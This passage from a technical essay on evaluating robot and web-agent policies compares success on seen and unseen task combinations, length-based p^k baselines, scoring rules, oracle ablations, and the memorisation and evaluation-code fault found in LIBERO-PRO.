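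This estimate is rough. GPT-6.1-Sol had only 10 rollouts per task against 50 for π0.5, so the 95% interval around its drop runs from about −2 to 15 points. Its commands went to the same low-level controller as π0.5's, but through a different interface that did not check for collisions, so some movements may have been hard for one system and easy for the other. The two systems also have different strengths, which shows up when the scores are divided by type of task:

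| Type of task | Tasks, seen / new | π0.5, seen | π0.5, new | GPT-6.1-Sol, seen | GPT-6.1-Sol, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put one object somewhere | 27 / 5 | 87.7% | 78.0% | 64.1% | 74.0% |
| Pass an object between the arms | 17 / 0 | 57.8% | – | 26.5% | – |
| Use a box or cabinet | 13 / 7 | 43.4% | 24.0% | 13.1% | 12.9% |
| Put two objects in one place | 0 / 3 | – | 1.3% | – | 20.0% |

GPT-6.1-Sol did no worse on new tasks than on seen tasks of the same type. Its score dropped 6.5 points because the composite suite has a different mix of tasks, with more that involve boxes and cabinets, which GPT-6.1-Sol can hardly do, and some that involve two objects. The drop would have been larger if the composite suite had included passing between arms, which GPT-6.1-Sol is also weak at. Testing a model with different strengths on the same two suites would have led to a different estimate of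 difficulty.

Comparing π0.5's scores on seen and new tasks of the same type avoids this problem. The box and cabinet tasks must be divided further, because five of the seven new ones require the robot to open, fill and close the container, while only three of the 13 seen ones do. On tasks with all three steps, π0.5 scored 26.0% when they were seen and 14.8% when they were new. On tasks that only required opening the container and putting something in, it scored 49.7% when they were seen and 47.0% when they were new.

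Twelve of the 15 new tasks have seen tasks of the same type. If the seen tasks had the same mix of types as those 12, π0.5 would score 55.7% on the seen tasks, against 46.5% on those 12, a gap of about 9 points, or about 5 if the carrot is excluded. Most of the 31-point drop therefore comes from the different mix of task types and from the three new tasks with two objects, on which π0.5 succeeded in 2 of 150 rollouts.

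### Two controls that use the same policy

Evaluators can also estimate *U\** directly by training a second copy of the policy on all the combinations, including the held-out ones. They then compare the two copies on the held-out tasks alone, so that only the training differs. For the kitchen, this takes one extra training run on all 16 pairs of object and colour. The second copy gets a third more data if evaluators keep the number of demonstrations per pair the same, or fewer demonstrations of each pair if they keep the total the same, so they should say which they chose.

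The other control is to rotate the held-out set, as with the four diagonals of the kitchen grid. Averaged over the four runs, the seen and unseen scores cover the same 16 pairs with equal weight, so a yellow jug that is awkward to grip lowers both by the same amount. This works only if evaluators can divide the whole grid into held-out sets of the same kind. Rotation cannot help with MESA's two-object tasks, because moving some of them into training would make it impossible to test whether the policy can do a two-object task without having practised one.

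### How much difficulty comes from length alone

If the steps of a task fail independently, the probability that the whole task succeeds is the product of the steps' success rates, or *p*^*k* for *k* steps that each succeed with probability *p*. With two arms, π0.5 put the lemon on the plate in 96% of rollouts and the lime in the bowl in 98%. If it were about as good at putting them in a basket, it should put both there about 94% of the time. It succeeded 2% of the time, so having to do two ordinary placements in a row cannot explain the failure.

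Length also changes the size of the gap even if newness does the same damage at every step. Suppose a policy has a 95% chance of completing each step of a seen task and a 90% chance for an unseen one:

| Steps | Seen | Unseen | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.0% | 90.0% | 5.0 |
| 3 | 85.7% | 72.9% | 12.8 |
| 8 | 66.3% | 43.0% | 23.3 |
| 20 | 35.8% | 12.2% | 23.7 |
| 40 | 12.9% | 1.5% | 11.4 |

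A 13-point gap on three-step tasks and a 23-point gap on eight-step tasks can therefore reflect the same weakness. To compare them, evaluators can divide the unseen score by the seen score and take the *k*-th root, where *k* is the number of steps. This gives 0.947 in every row of the table.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) report how success falls with task length in *Learning Simple Test-Time Environments for LLM Web Agents*. Their benchmark, CompWoB+, joins simple parts of web pages into one page for a language-model agent to operate. It has 100 tasks at each size from three to eight components. The prediction in the table uses the score on three components to estimate *p*, the chance of success on each component. Qwen3-8B scored 85% on three components, so *p* is 0.85^(1/3) = 0.947, and its predicted score on eight is 0.947^8, or about 65%.

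| Model | Three components | Eight, predicted | Eight, observed | Eight, after splitting up the page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 85% | 65% | 19% | 61% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 97% | 92% | 46% | 88% |

Both models did much worse than predicted. Chance does not explain this, because even the low ends of the 95% intervals for the three-component scores would give predictions of about 49% and 79%. The assumption that steps succeed independently is questionable, but the most obvious violation, some pages being easier than others, makes the shortfall larger. Suppose every step is certain to succeed on half of the pages, and each step succeeds 80% of the time on the other half. The average step then succeeds 90% of the time, which predicts 43% for eight steps, but the true success rate is 58% because all the steps on an easy page succeed together.

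The more likely explanation is that *p* falls as pages grow. All the components sit on one page, so with more components the agent has to find each one among more irrelevant material and keep track of a longer instruction. By the same calculation, Qwen3-8B's success per component drops from 94.7% with three components to 81.3% with eight, and GPT-4o-mini's drops from 99.0% to 90.8%.

Li and colleagues consider the decline consistent with a failure of compositional generalisation. But the models were not trained on pages of any size, so eight-component pages were no newer to them than three-component ones. The decline therefore measures how much harder longer tasks are for these models. Trouble with combining parts may or may not contribute to that difficulty.

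In the method behind the table's last column, the agent splits the page into smaller parts, tries actions on them and uses the successful attempts as examples for the whole page. This brings both models close to the *p*^*k* prediction, which supports the idea that clutter was the main problem. However, a program checked each trial action and the agent could retry after a failure, so feedback may have contributed as much as the simpler view.

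Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o-mini are small models from earlier generations, so their scores are weak evidence of what current agents can do with eight components. The pattern also appears in a stronger model. GPT-6.1-Sol completed 64% to 74% of MESA's single-object tasks, which predicts 41% to 55% for two objects, but it completed 20%. That 20% comes from 30 rollouts, with a 95% interval of about 10% to 37%, so this shortfall is less certain than the one on web pages. The model also had the same time and tool-call limits for two placements as for one.

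### Measuring length without reference to the agent

To match seen and unseen tasks by length, evaluators need a way to count steps. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) defines a task's intrinsic horizon, *H\**, as the smallest number of effective actions with which an optimal policy could complete it. In the paper's example, finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200 on a website takes eight actions, including searching, filtering by price, sorting by rating and checking out. *H\** stays at eight even if an agent fails at one simple step and repeats it 50 times, whereas counting the agent's own actions would turn a short task into a long one. Evaluators can find *H\** from expert demonstrations, from a program that solves the task or from a formal description of the task. MAGMA-Bench uses a similar measure, the number of skill calls in an expert's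 solution.

Wang and colleagues lengthen tasks in two ways for their benchmark, HORIZON. They can insert necessary steps into an existing task, such as an extra permission check on a computer system. They can also join several tasks into one, and then

*H\** = *H*₁\* + *H*₂\* + … + ε

where ε, which is never negative, counts the extra actions needed to manage several goals, such as checking that the robot did not knock over the first stack of blocks while building the second. For a joined task, evaluators therefore cannot simply add up the lengths of the parts. They also need to include ε when they compare its success with a *p*^*k* prediction.

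Tasks with the same number of subgoals are not always equally hard. Suppose that in the kitchen, the shelf is behind a closed door and the tray is on the counter. "Rinse the mug, weigh it, put it on the tray" and "rinse the mug, weigh it, put it on the shelf" both have three subgoals, but the second also requires opening the door. If most held-out tasks end at the shelf and most training tasks end at the tray, the unseen tasks are longer on average, and part of the performance gap comes from having to open the door. Evaluators can check for this before training any policy by computing *H\** for every task and comparing the averages of the two sets.

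The value of *H\** depends on what counts as one action, so eight clicks on a website are not usefully comparable to eight robot movements. Wang and colleagues note that robots can fail after a few steps while web agents cope with a similar number, so comparisons work only within one domain. Two tasks with the same *H\** can also differ in difficulty, because pushing a bowl and threading a needle might each count as one action. After matching the sets by length, evaluators still need one of the other controls to check for such differences.

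## Scoring long tasks so that a failure can be located

Even when seen and unseen tasks are equally hard, the gap between them depends on how evaluators score a rollout. Four scores are common for long tasks:

- Whole-task completion is the share of rollouts in which the robot reaches every subgoal.
- Ordered success is the share in which it reaches every subgoal in the order that the instruction gives.
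- The share of subgoals completed gives credit for partial progress. Bernat and colleagues compute this share for each MAGMA-Bench episode and then average over episodes, so that long episodes don't count for more than short ones.
- Average chain length is the mean number of subgoals that the robot completes in the right order before its first failure.

In an invented example, the kitchen robot gets 10 rollouts on seen sequences of three subgoals and 10 on unseen ones, such as "rinse the mug, warm it, then weigh it".

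| What the robot did | Seen | Unseen |
|---|---|---|
| All three subgoals in the right order | 6 | 2 |
| All three, with the last two swapped | 0 | 3 |
| The first two, then failed | 2 | 4 |
| Only the first | 1 | 1 |
| Nothing | 1 | 0 |

The same 20 rollouts give four different gaps:

| Score | Seen | Unseen | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-task completion, in any order | 60% | 50% | 10 points |
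| Ordered success | 60% | 20% | 40 points |
| Share of subgoals completed, in any order | 77% | 80% | −3 points |
| Average chain length | 2.3 | 1.8 | 0.5 subgoals |

On the unseen sequences, the robot often warmed and weighed the mug in the wrong order, an error that lowers only the ordered success and chain length scores. It completed a slightly larger share of subgoals on unseen sequences than on seen ones, because it always completed the first subgoal in the unseen sequences.

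Real results can depend just as much on the scoring rule. In HeLM's button-pressing tests, a robot can earn two thirds of the credit for a wrong sequence of three presses. When Kim and colleagues counted only fully correct sequences, the rival systems' scores fell to nearly zero on most tasks.

### Average chain length

The best-known use of chain length is *CALVIN* (2021), a benchmark in which a simulated robot arm follows written instructions. The usual test has 1,000 sequences of five instructions. The scene carries over from one instruction to the next, and the first failure ends the sequence. If SR₁ is the share of sequences in which the robot completes at least one instruction, SR₂ the share with at least two, and so on, then, as *What Should Robot Policies Learn to Predict?* (2026) sets out,

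average chain length = SR₁ + SR₂ + SR₃ + SR₄ + SR₅

*RoboSeed* (2026) reports a model that completed at least one instruction in 88.9% of sequences and all five in 57.1%, with an average length of 3.625. After the first instruction, the model completed each instruction it reached about 89.5% of the time on average (the fourth root of 57.1/88.9), so its later steps were on average about as reliable as its first.

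Two policies with nearly the same average can fail at different points. *Long-horizon Compositional Manipulation via Meta-Network Dynamic Adaptation* (2026) compares a new method, SPELL, with an earlier policy, FLOWER. SPELL completed an average of 4.58 out of five instructions and FLOWER 4.53, but SPELL completed all five 8 percentage points more often. The average is the sum of the rates of completing at least one, two, three, four and five instructions, so FLOWER's first four rates must have totalled about 3 points more than SPELL's.

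Both policies were trained in three CALVIN environments and tested in a fourth, so their scores, like those from ALFWorld's new rooms, do not measure the gap between seen and unseen combinations.

### What partial credit can hide

A robot can have a high average score for partial progress without finishing any tasks. In a four-object task from *Flow-Support-Weighted Proposals for Test-Time Verified VLA Policies* (2026), a robot that lifts all four objects but places none correctly gets 0.64. A mean of 0.64 could therefore come from a robot that never finishes the task, or from one that finishes it in 64% of rollouts and scores zero in the rest.

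Progress and completion often differ widely in published results. In *Replan for Error Recovery* (2026), Qwen3.8-Max averaged 82.06% progress on episodes with more than 10 subtasks but finished only 44.95% of them. In *RoboLab* (2026), π0.5 finished 13.5% of complex tasks with an average score of 0.44, and even its failed episodes averaged 0.35. Partial credit helps find where rollouts stop, but the size of a gap in partial credit depends on how many points the evaluators give each milestone.

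### Floor and ceiling effects

A policy that fails every task has no gap in success rate between seen and unseen combinations. *PAIR* (Pyo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested two vision-language-action models on 40 household tasks in a simulated smart home, where the human demonstrations averaged 9.9 subtasks. Each model ran alone, with a planner, and with a planner that could also operate appliances through software. None of the six versions finished any of its 120 episodes, so any split of the tasks would have shown a gap of zero.

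Scores for single subtasks are more useful at this level. π0.5 on its own completed 38.0% of the navigation subtasks, 12.6% of the picking subtasks and none of the placing subtasks. It completed 14.7% of all subtasks when every completed subtask counted, but only 8.9% when counting stopped at the first miss.

Scores slightly above the floor are also hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues, whose simulated robot put objects into containers and pressed buttons, ran another experiment with human demonstrations. They trained on 9 of 27 tasks, and success was 11.67% on those and 12.96% on the other 18. They regard the similar rates as preliminary evidence of generalisation. The successes do give some support for this, because a pure lookup policy would have scored near zero on the new tasks. But success on the trained tasks was so low that the rate on new tasks could not have been more than 12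 points lower. The scores also don't show why almost nine in ten rollouts failed.

A test can be too easy to separate policies. *StructRL* (2026) compares four ways of improving π0.5 by reinforcement learning on CALVIN. The resulting policies complete an average of 4.652 to 4.775 out of 5 instructions in a row, and all of them complete the first instruction at least 99.6% of the time. They differ slightly more in how often they complete all five, which ranges from 84.5% to 88.0%. Longer chains would leave more room for differences.

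### Replacing one part with the correct answer

Many long-task systems combine a planner, which decides the next subtask, with a policy that carries it out. Evaluators can find out which part limits the system by replacing the other with an oracle. In Pyo and colleagues' experiments, the policy π0.5 got through 6.6% of its plan on average with a learned planner and 6.3% with perfect plans. Better plans made no difference because the policy failed so early, but the planner was also weak. When Pyo and colleagues kept the planner and replaced the policy with scripted actions that always succeed, it got through only 34.1% of the plan. The best of five planners, GPT-6 Luna, reached 57.3%.

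Comparing a policy's score with the p^k baseline can show how much of a shortfall comes from each part of the system. Wen and colleagues report that π0.5 succeeded on 85.0% of atomic tasks in their benchmark. If its subgoals succeeded independently at that rate, it would complete about 4.7 in a row on their sequences of 6 to 18 subgoals. Given the whole instruction at once, it completed 0.93 on average. When a separate program kept track of the plan, located the objects and decided when to move on, the same policy completed 3.60. Roughly 70% of the shortfall therefore came from the work that program took over. The rest may come from moving between skills, or from some skills being much weaker than the average.

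An oracle can also remove information that the policy needs. Wang and colleagues built one that gave their policy only the instruction for the current stage. On the task with independent steps, this reduced the gap between seen and unseen combinations. But in the task where the container for the first object depends on the container named for the second, a policy that saw one stage at a time could not reliably choose the right container.

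### RoboCombine

In *Exploring the Limits of Combinatorial Generalization in Embodied Manipulation*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) first took a vision-language-action model trained on atomic tasks and trained it further on a mixture of atomic and composed demonstrations. Its ordered success was 40.0% on the trained combinations, 15.0% on combinations that partly overlapped with them and 4.4% on combinations that did not overlap. The average over both untrained sets was 7.7%, about 32 points lower than on the trained combinations.

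A model that fails on an unseen combination may have memorised sequence templates, but it may also have chosen the wrong second skill, switched to it at the wrong moment, or performed the right skill badly. The RoboCombine benchmark is designed to separate these causes. It joins atomic tasks for a simulated robot into 19 ordered pairs, such as placing a cup on a coaster and then bread in a basket. Policies train only on the atomic tasks, so there is no score on seen combinations to subtract. Each policy gets 20 rollouts per pair, or 380 in total.

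During a rollout, a control program gives the policy one atomic instruction at a time. A language model works out the order of the subtasks from the full command. A small network estimates from the camera image how close the current subtask is to completion, and the program switches to the next instruction when the estimate is high enough. The evaluators can replace either with the correct answer, which gives four modes:

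| Mode | Order of subtasks | Moment of switching | Skills | What the change from the row above isolates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted | Predicted | Predicted | Original | – |
| Ordered | Correct | Predicted | Original | Errors in planning the order |
| Oracle | Correct | Correct | Original | Switching too early or too late |
| Enhanced | Correct | Correct | Improved | Weakness in the skills themselves |

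Zhang and colleagues define the predicted mode but give no results for it, so the effect of planning errors is unknown. They do report how each policy performed when given the full command as one instruction. The atomic scores below are averages over 50 tasks from earlier publications.

| Policy | Atomic tasks | One long instruction | Correct order | Correct order and timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
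| Motus | 88.7% | 10.0% | 17.4% | 19.7% |
| FastWAM | 91.9% | 2.6% | 3.7% | 6.1% |
| LingBot-VLA | 86.5% | 2.6% | 2.6% | 3.2% |
| π0.5 | 82.7% | 0.3% | 0.8% | 1.6% |

Correct timing added at most 2.4 points, and the difference for Motus is small enough to be due to chance. Motus would complete about 79% of pairs if it performed both subtasks as reliably as it performs atomic tasks, but it completed only 19.7% even with the right instruction at the right time, so most of the failures must come from carrying out the subtasks.

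The failures also depend on the particular pair of subtasks. After placing the cup on the coaster, Motus went on to put the bread in the basket in 75% of rollouts, but it completed the pair in only 10% when the next subtask was to put a fan on a pad. FastWAM had the opposite result, with 10% for the bread and 75% for the fan.

### When a skill starts where another ended

Zhang and colleagues study the joins between subtasks using transition conversion, the share of rollouts that complete the whole pair among those that complete the first subtask. The same measure can be used at each join of a longer task. Of the invented kitchen rollouts that completed the first subgoal, 8 of 9 seen ones and 6 of 10 unseen ones went on to the correct second subgoal. From the second subgoal to the third, 6 of 8 seen rollouts and 2 of 6 unseen ones continued correctly. The unseen sequences lost rollouts at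 both joins but none at the first subgoal.

In RoboCombine, Zhang and colleagues attribute many failures to what they call the start-state gap, which probably stopped π0.5 after the first step of its CoMani sequence. Atomic demonstrations begin from a standard position, so a policy may be able to put bread in a basket from there but fail when its arm is still stretched out over the coaster.

Their remedy adds new starting positions to the atomic training data. They collect arm and object positions from near the end of successful atomic demonstrations, restart single skills from those positions, and train on an equal mixture of standard and new starts. The policy, a version of π0.5, never trains on a composed task. They compare the remedy with two controls, and always supply the correct order and timing of the subtasks. One control trains on random changes to the starting position, and the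 other returns the arm to its standard position between subtasks but leaves the objects where they were.

| Version | Ordered success | Rollouts that completed the first subtask | Transition conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 2.63% | 133 of 380 | 7.5% |
| Random starting positions | 4.21% | 128 of 380 | 12.5% |
| Arm reset between subtasks | 9.47% | 121 of 380 | 29.8% |
| Remedy | 18.16% | 173 of 380 | 39.9% |

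The counts in the third column are calculated from the two published rates. Randomly varying the starting positions helped only a little, so the remedy's benefit comes mainly from using realistic positions. Resetting the arm raised conversion from 7.5% to 29.8%, which is good evidence that the arm's position at the join causes many of the failures.

But the start-state gap cannot explain all the failures. The base policy completed the first subtask in only 35% of rollouts, although no other skill came before it. The scenes may be harder than the atomic ones because they contain the objects for two tasks. The remedy also raised the number of completed first subtasks, but if that had been its only effect, about 13 rollouts would have succeeded instead of 69, so most of its benefit came at the join. More than four in five rollouts still failed with the remedy, and Motus did slightly better without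 it.

Rui, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Semantic Handoff Failures in Agent-Orchestrated Vision-Language-Action Skill Composition*, found a similar problem in simulated household tasks. Their skills, also based on π0.5, succeeded in 90 of 104 attempts when the simulator restored a clean starting state from a demonstration. In 30 rollouts of whole tasks averaging about 12 steps, the robot completed an average of 19.5% of the steps. If each step had succeeded independently at the 90-in-104 rate, it would have completed about 44%.

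Rui and colleagues describe how one skill can end in a state that makes the next skill harder. Opening a door can move the next object out of the camera's view, and a robot that has walked to within sight of a can may still be too far away to grasp it. The success rates for single skills and whole tasks are not strictly comparable, because a vision-language model judged the single skills, with human review, while a person scored the whole tasks from video.

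### Thirteen tasks on a real robot

Zhang and colleagues also tested π0.5 on a two-armed robot that opened drawers, pressed buttons and moved objects. They trained the model on 16 atomic tasks and tested it on 13 composed tasks of two to five steps, with five rollouts each. The published table gives mean progress, not success rates. In a two-step task, a rollout scores 0.2 for starting the first step, 0.5 for completing it, 0.7 for switching to the second and 1.0 for completing both. A robot can therefore average 0.7 without ever completing the second step.

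Averaging the published scores within each group of tasks gives:

| Method | Trained combinations (4 tasks) | Partly overlapping (5 tasks) | No overlap (4 tasks) | All 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One long instruction, atomic training only | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| One long instruction, also trained on the four combinations | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Step by step, correct order | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
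| Step by step, correct order and timing | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| The same with the remedy | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.80 |

The step-by-step policies had not trained on any combinations, so all three groups were equally new to them. They did best on the group with no overlap, which suggests its tasks were easier. The trained combinations were longer on average, and some relied on weak skills, such as taking a cube out of the drawer, which the robot managed in 3 of 10 attempts or fewer. The policy trained on composed tasks still fell from 0.57 to 0.05, so the raw gap probably understates the effect of newness.

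The remedy improved 8 of the 13 tasks and made one worse. With only five rollouts per task, the average increase from 0.75 to 0.80 is weak evidence by itself, although the simulation also showed an improvement.

### RoboHiMan

*RoboHiMan* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests planners and policies separately and together. It has 12 composed tasks for a simulated robot, such as taking a box out of a drawer and putting it in a cupboard, and the test includes versions with changed colours, lighting or camera positions. The largest training set has demonstrations of all the atomic tasks and four of the composed ones.

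Each policy ran both alone and with a rule-based planner, which gave it annotated sub-instructions and moved to the next one when the gripper's contact with objects changed. With the largest training set, the RVT-2 policy completed none of the composed tasks alone, 1.3% with a learned planner and 39.5% with the rule-based planner. In a separate test on recorded images, the learned planner named the current subtask correctly only 30.5% of the time. Planning was a severe bottleneck, but the policy still failed about 60% of the time with the rule-based planner.

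Success on atomic tasks was a poor predictor of success on composed tasks. After training only on the basic atomic tasks, the policy 3D Diffuser Actor completed 75.9% of atomic tasks and RVT-2 completed 59.0%. With the rule-based planner, 3D Diffuser Actor completed 0.4% of composed tasks and RVT-2 completed 28.1%.

Chen and colleagues also compared scores on the four composed tasks that were in the largest training set with scores on the eight that were not. RVT-2 and 3D Diffuser Actor scored fairly low on both groups, while π0 and π0.5 did moderately well on the seen tasks and failed almost completely on the unseen ones. π0.5 completed 10.5% of all composed tasks, which implies roughly 30% of the seen ones if the tasks counted equally and nearly all its successes were there. The rule-based planner gave π0.5 its sub-instructions, so the gap cannot be due to a failure to plan the new sequence.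 Likely explanations are poor execution, a failure to follow familiar instructions in an unfamiliar situation, and a planner that moved to the next instruction too early.

On a real robot, the rule-based planner raised π0.5's success on composed tasks from 17.5% to 47.5%. When the researchers added distractors, moved objects or interfered during the task, the planner raised success from 10.0% to 27.5%.

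### Counting only tasks whose parts were solved

Evaluators can also ask whether a system solves a composed task when it has already solved each part, but the tasks used to test the parts need to closely match the composed one. In *Mind2Act World* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the strongest agent succeeded in 52.7% of episodes that mainly required memory and reasoning, 39.0% of those that mainly required precise movement and 12.0% of those that required both. If the two abilities were independent, the combined rate would be about 21%. However, the three groups contain different tasks, and demonstrations for the combined group average 99.6 seconds, against about 41 seconds for the others, so part of the shortfall probably comes from length.

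Liu, Yang and Lei (2026), in *One Word, Different Action*, recorded the candidate objects and actions in real robot scenes and asked language models to choose among them by following written rules. A composed instruction might say to choose exactly two objects, excluding a third. For each composed instruction, they also gave the models its rules separately in the same scene. Conditional composition success is the share of composed tasks a model solved, out of those for which it solved every rule separately.

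| Model | Single rules | Composed tasks | Conditional composition success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 99.4% | 94.9% | 81.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84.4% | 64.5% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 97.8% | 83.6% | 61.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 87.8% | 82.8% | 92.9% |

Qwen2.5-7B has the worst accuracy on composed tasks but a perfect conditional score. It solved only 5% of the tasks that combined excluding one object with not acting on another. However, the conditional score left out most of those tasks because the model made errors on the single rules. Evaluators who use this score should therefore also report how many tasks it includes.

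GLM-5 and Mistral-7B have lower conditional scores than overall accuracy, which is surprising because the conditional score counts only tasks whose parts the model had solved. Liu and colleagues seem to count whole families of four related instructions for the conditional score and single instructions for accuracy, which would make the conditional score stricter. The models only chose actions and never moved a robot, so the results measure understanding but not execution where one part of a task leads into the next.

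### Gaps that come from the joins

A robot can recombine its subgoals correctly and still have a large gap between seen and unseen sequences. Suppose the kitchen robot has never trained on "weigh the mug, then warm it". It weighs the mug and turns to the microwave as instructed, but drops the mug because its grip is different from the one it uses after rinsing. It drops the mug less often on seen sequences because it has practised every transition between subgoals. Ordered success therefore falls on the unseen sequence, just as it would if the robot had replayed a memorised order. Either way, the robot has failed to carry out a new sequence, but the lower score is not evidence that it ignored the new instruction.

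To test whether the arm's position at the start of each subgoal causes the gap between seen and unseen combinations, evaluators can repeat the unseen rollouts and return the arm to its standard position between subgoals. If the gap mostly closes, the arm's position was the main cause. They should repeat the seen rollouts in the same way, because a reset may help or hinder those too. Resetting the arm does not correct misplaced objects, so any remaining gap may still come from the transitions between subgoals. In simulation, evaluators can also restore the whole scene to a state from which a demonstration of the next subgoal began.

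These comparisons need a record of each rollout that includes when the robot reached each subgoal and the first subgoal it missed. Evaluators can calculate all the scores in this section from these records, but not from a published average.

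## Telling replayed training sequences from faults in the test

A robot that does an old task when the instruction is for a new one may be replaying a memorised sequence, or the evaluation software may never have given it the new instruction. Researchers have found both problems on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm follows written instructions.

### LIBERO and its near-perfect scores

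*Efficient Sensorimotor Learning for Open-world Robot Manipulation* (2025) describes how LIBERO's makers used a program to generate 130 tasks for research on lifelong learning, in which a robot learns one task after another. Most evaluations of vision-language-action models now use four suites of ten tasks. The Spatial tasks differ in where a bowl starts, and the Object tasks differ in which grocery goes into a basket. The Goal tasks share one scene. Most Long tasks have two subgoals, such as putting two coffee pots on a stove.

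Many policies score above 90% on these suites. But Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the test tasks are the same as the training tasks, apart from tiny changes in where the objects start. A standard LIBERO score therefore covers only seen combinations, and a policy could get it by replaying training sequences.

In *Auditing Manipulation Benchmarks Before Training*, Allada, Bhatia and colleagues built a controller that receives no image or instruction. It uses the task number to look up the average positions of the target and the basket in the benchmark's stored starting states, then moves to them. On the task of putting alphabet soup in the basket, it succeeded in 25 of 30 rollouts. The task file allows the soup to start anywhere in a 5 cm square, but it starts at the same point in all 50 stored states, as the target does in six of the ten Object tasks. When Allada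 and colleagues drew new starting points from the whole square, the controller succeeded in only 10 of 30 rollouts. It succeeded in all 30 when given the soup's true position, so the new points were not too hard to reach. The experiment covers one task and does not show that trained policies use this shortcut.

Trained models can also reach high scores without general skill. *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (2026) describes a probe model that lacks general manipulation ability. It came within one percentage point of the best published result on three of the four suites, including Spatial, where it scored 99.0% against 99.8% for the best policy. The paper draws conclusions only about the benchmark, since a capable policy would also score high.

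### The collapse in LIBERO-PRO

Zhou and colleagues changed the LIBERO tasks in several ways. They altered the look of objects, moved objects to new positions, reworded instructions, changed the background, and wrote new tasks by replacing the target object or the action. Every object and action in the new tasks occurs somewhere in training, so these are unseen combinations. They ran three vision-language-action models for 50 rollouts per task. Each cell gives the published average success for OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5, in that order:

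| Suite | Standard | Objects moved | New task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 98% / 97% / 98% | 0% / 0% / 20% | 0% / 0% / 1% |
| Object | 99% / 98% / 98% | 0% / 0% / 17% | 0% / 0% / 1% |
| Goal | 98% / 92% / 97% | 0% / 0% / 38% | 0% / 0% / 0% |
| Long | 93% / 82% / 93% | 0% / 0% / 8% | 0% / 0% / 1% |

Rewording the instruction lowered scores by at most 8 points, and changing how the objects looked lowered them by at most 12. Zhou and colleagues concluded that high scores on LIBERO come from rote memorisation. When they replaced the salad dressing with alphabet soup, the robot still made the same movement and tried to pick up the soup. It also put the salad dressing in the basket when the instruction was "xxx". A model that could put the bowl on the stove and could turn on the stove consistently failed when one instruction asked for both.

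π0.5's average of 38% on the Goal suite hides a sharp split between tasks. It succeeded in 88% to 98% of rollouts on four tasks and in none on the other six.

### Changes that alter the required action

*When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) divides test changes into two kinds. A nuisance change leaves the required action the same, such as telling the kitchen robot to "wash the red mug" instead of "rinse the red mug", or using a mug with a different pattern. A counterfactual change requires a different action, because the mug and the bowl have been swapped or the instruction now asks for the bowl.

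A policy that replays training sequences should do well after nuisance changes and badly after counterfactual ones. Averaging over both kinds hides this pattern. In the corrected results below, π0.5 averages 56% over the four changes to the Object suite, which looks like moderate robustness, but none of the four scores is close to 56%.

### When the policy gets the old instruction

Chen and colleagues also corrected a fault in LIBERO-PRO. The benchmark stores each new instruction inside the file that defines the task, but the released evaluation code reads the instruction from the file name, which still has the old wording. The policy therefore receives the old instruction while the software scores it on the new task. The benchmark's maintainers have acknowledged the fault.

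With this code, even a policy that followed its instructions perfectly would score zero on every new task. If the original experiments used it, their new-task scores cannot show whether the policy memorised its training sequences. The scores for reworded instructions would be uninformative too, because the policy would have received the familiar wording. The same may be true of the "xxx" test, since a robot that never receives the nonsense would behave as usual.

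The table gives π0.5's success after the correction, with Zhou and colleagues' figure in brackets. Each corrected figure comes from 500 rollouts.

| Suite | Standard | Reworded | New look | Positions swapped | New target or action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 98.4% (98%) | 98.0% (97%) | 98.0% (97%) | 46.6% (20%) | 53.0% (1%) |
| Object | 98.6% (98%) | 99.0% (96%) | 94.4% (98%) | 18.2% (17%) | 11.0% (1%) |
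| Goal | 96.4% (97%) | 94.6% (97%) | 88.8% (97%) | 34.2% (38%) | 21.2% (0%) |
| Long | 91.8% (93%) | 90.8% (93%) | 66.8% (92%) | 9.4% (8%) | 17.0% (1%) |

With the right instruction, π0.5 completed at least some of the new tasks in every suite, and more than half of them on Spatial. Its scores with reworded instructions stayed high, so that part of the original result still holds when the test is run correctly. But its scores on new tasks are still 45 to 88 points below its scores on the standard tasks, so the fault in the test explains only part of the drop.

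The fault did not affect the rollouts with swapped positions, because their instructions stay the same. On these rollouts, the two studies agree within four points on three suites, but the score on Spatial rose from 20% to 46.6%. The studies must therefore differ in something other than the instruction, such as the policy's version or settings. Running one policy with both versions of the code would isolate the effect of the fault.

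Chen and colleagues also checked that the new tasks were possible. They wrote an oracle that finds the target object's name in the delivered instruction and picks up that object, using its exact position from the simulator. It succeeded in 90 of 100 rollouts on the new Object tasks, where π0.5 scored 11.0%. Because the oracle depends on the delivered instruction, it would have exposed the faulty code by fetching the wrong object. An oracle that took its target from the scoring rule would have succeeded even with the faulty code. The test does not show that a policy could learn these tasks from camera images and the training data.

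### What the robot did instead

Success rates, such as those on RoboCombine's trained and untrained combinations, cannot show whether a failing robot replayed a task from training or attempted the new one and made a mistake. Chen and colleagues therefore watched 381 rollouts of π0.5 in which they had changed the instruction or the scene. An annotator compared each rollout with the original task, the requested task and the other tasks in the training data.

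| What the robot did | Rollouts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The original task | 200 | 52% |
| Another trained task | 59 | 15% |
| A mixture of trained tasks | 5 | 1% |
| The new request, at least approximately | 101 | 27% |
| No coherent movement | 16 | 4% |

The robot followed a familiar behaviour in 69% of rollouts and moved incoherently in 4%. A policy that was merely confused by an unfamiliar scene would probably have moved incoherently much more often. In 90 of the rollouts, the familiar behaviour could still have been right, for example because the target had moved only 10 cm. Excluding those rollouts, the share of familiar behaviour is 87%.

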